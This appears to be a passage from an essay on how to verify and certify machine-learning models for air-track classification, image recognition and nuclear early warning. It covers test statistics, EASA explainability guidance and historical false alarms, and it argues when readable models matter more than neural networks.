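Image classifiers are harder to verify, because nobody can define a tank in terms of pixels. Engineers can instead prove that no small change in brightness will alter the label a network gives a particular image. This protects against some kinds of noise and deliberate tampering, but a network that recognises a tank by the grass around it could still pass the test. ACAS Xu was unusually well suited to verification, since it had five meaningful inputs and a table of approved answers to reproduce.

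### What certification asks

In civil aviation, engineers usually have to show that a failure that could destroy an aircraft will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Tests can't establish this directly. As a rule of thumb, N independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

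Certification relies partly on knowledge of how a system works. For ordinary software, engineers link each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. They can't do this with a trained network, because no particular weight corresponds to a requirement. Delseny and colleagues list explainability among the main challenges for certifying learned models, along with robustness, verifiability and the difficulty of specifying the task.

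The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning separates explanations by who receives them. Developers and accident investigators need to know how the system produced its results. The user in the cockpit or control room needs understandable, relevant information in the right amount of detail and at the right time. Under the guidance, explanations supplement tests and other evidence but don't replace them. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not fully autonomous ones, and it doesn't bind armed forces. Still, it is more specific than any of the military texts about what different people need from an explanation.

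### A war that nobody can rehearse

Early warning of nuclear attack is the hardest of the three decisions to test. For 99% of its alarms to be real, the hypothetical warning system could raise no more than about one false alarm per 10 million harmless events. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, engineers would need about 30 million harmless events without a false alarm, which would take 82 years at 1,000 events a day.

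Satellites and radars record harmless events such as sunlight on clouds, space launches and missile tests, so engineers can test a new model for false alarms on real recordings without connecting it to anything. There are no real recordings for testing whether it would miss an attack, so the training cases have to come from a simulator. If the test cases come from the same simulator, a score of 99.9% measures how well the model recognizes the attacks that the simulator's designers imagined, and a real enemy would have good reasons to plan a different one.

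Simulations also leave out whatever their designers didn't think of. In October 1960, the American warning system raised a false alarm because it wasn't prepared for the echoes that a new radar in Greenland picked up from the rising moon. In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into the live warning system by mistake and appeared on the displays as a real attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

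The lack of data is a good argument for readable models here. If a warning depends on separate steps, such as detecting the heat of a rocket engine, estimating the missile's path, and deciding whether the number of missiles and their paths amount to an attack, engineers can test the first two on real launches. Only the third has no real examples, and people can at least argue about it openly. A network trained to go from raw signals to the final alarm would mix the tested and untested parts together.

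### What this means for tracks, images and warnings

For air tracks, a rule like Rudin's would have little downside. The inputs are few and meaningful enough to allow both readable models and proofs about their behavior, so a buyer could ask for both. The buyer might still accept a neural network if it was clearly better on new tracks and was proven to follow rules for airliners and friendly return routes. Wood's advice applies whichever model is chosen, because a crew with one minute to decide has no time to study even a decision tree. The crew needs drills in which some apparent missiles turn out to be friendly aircraft with broken transponders.

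For images, a strict ban would remove the methods that currently work best, and Rudin's condition requires one only if a readable model does equally well. The milder rule still makes sense, provided the supplier compares the models on new scenes, with and without the background. Training with the system is also more practical than for missiles, since analysts can look at thousands of labelled images and learn which mistakes to expect. That works better with photographs than with radar images, because people can often recognise a vehicle in a photograph for themselves. The case for allowing a network is much stronger when its label prompts an analyst to look again than when the label goes straight to a weapon.

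For nuclear warning, all three approaches are limited by the lack of data from real attacks. Nobody can measure how much accuracy a readable model would lose at detecting a real attack, no crew can practise on one, and any proof would be about a simulated attack. That is a strong reason to keep an unexplained model from being the sole basis for an alarm. A network might be safer if used to suggest innocent causes, such as sunlight or a space launch, because real recordings of those exist. But officers could come to rely on it to dismiss alarms, and nobody could test whether it would also find an innocent cause for a real attack.
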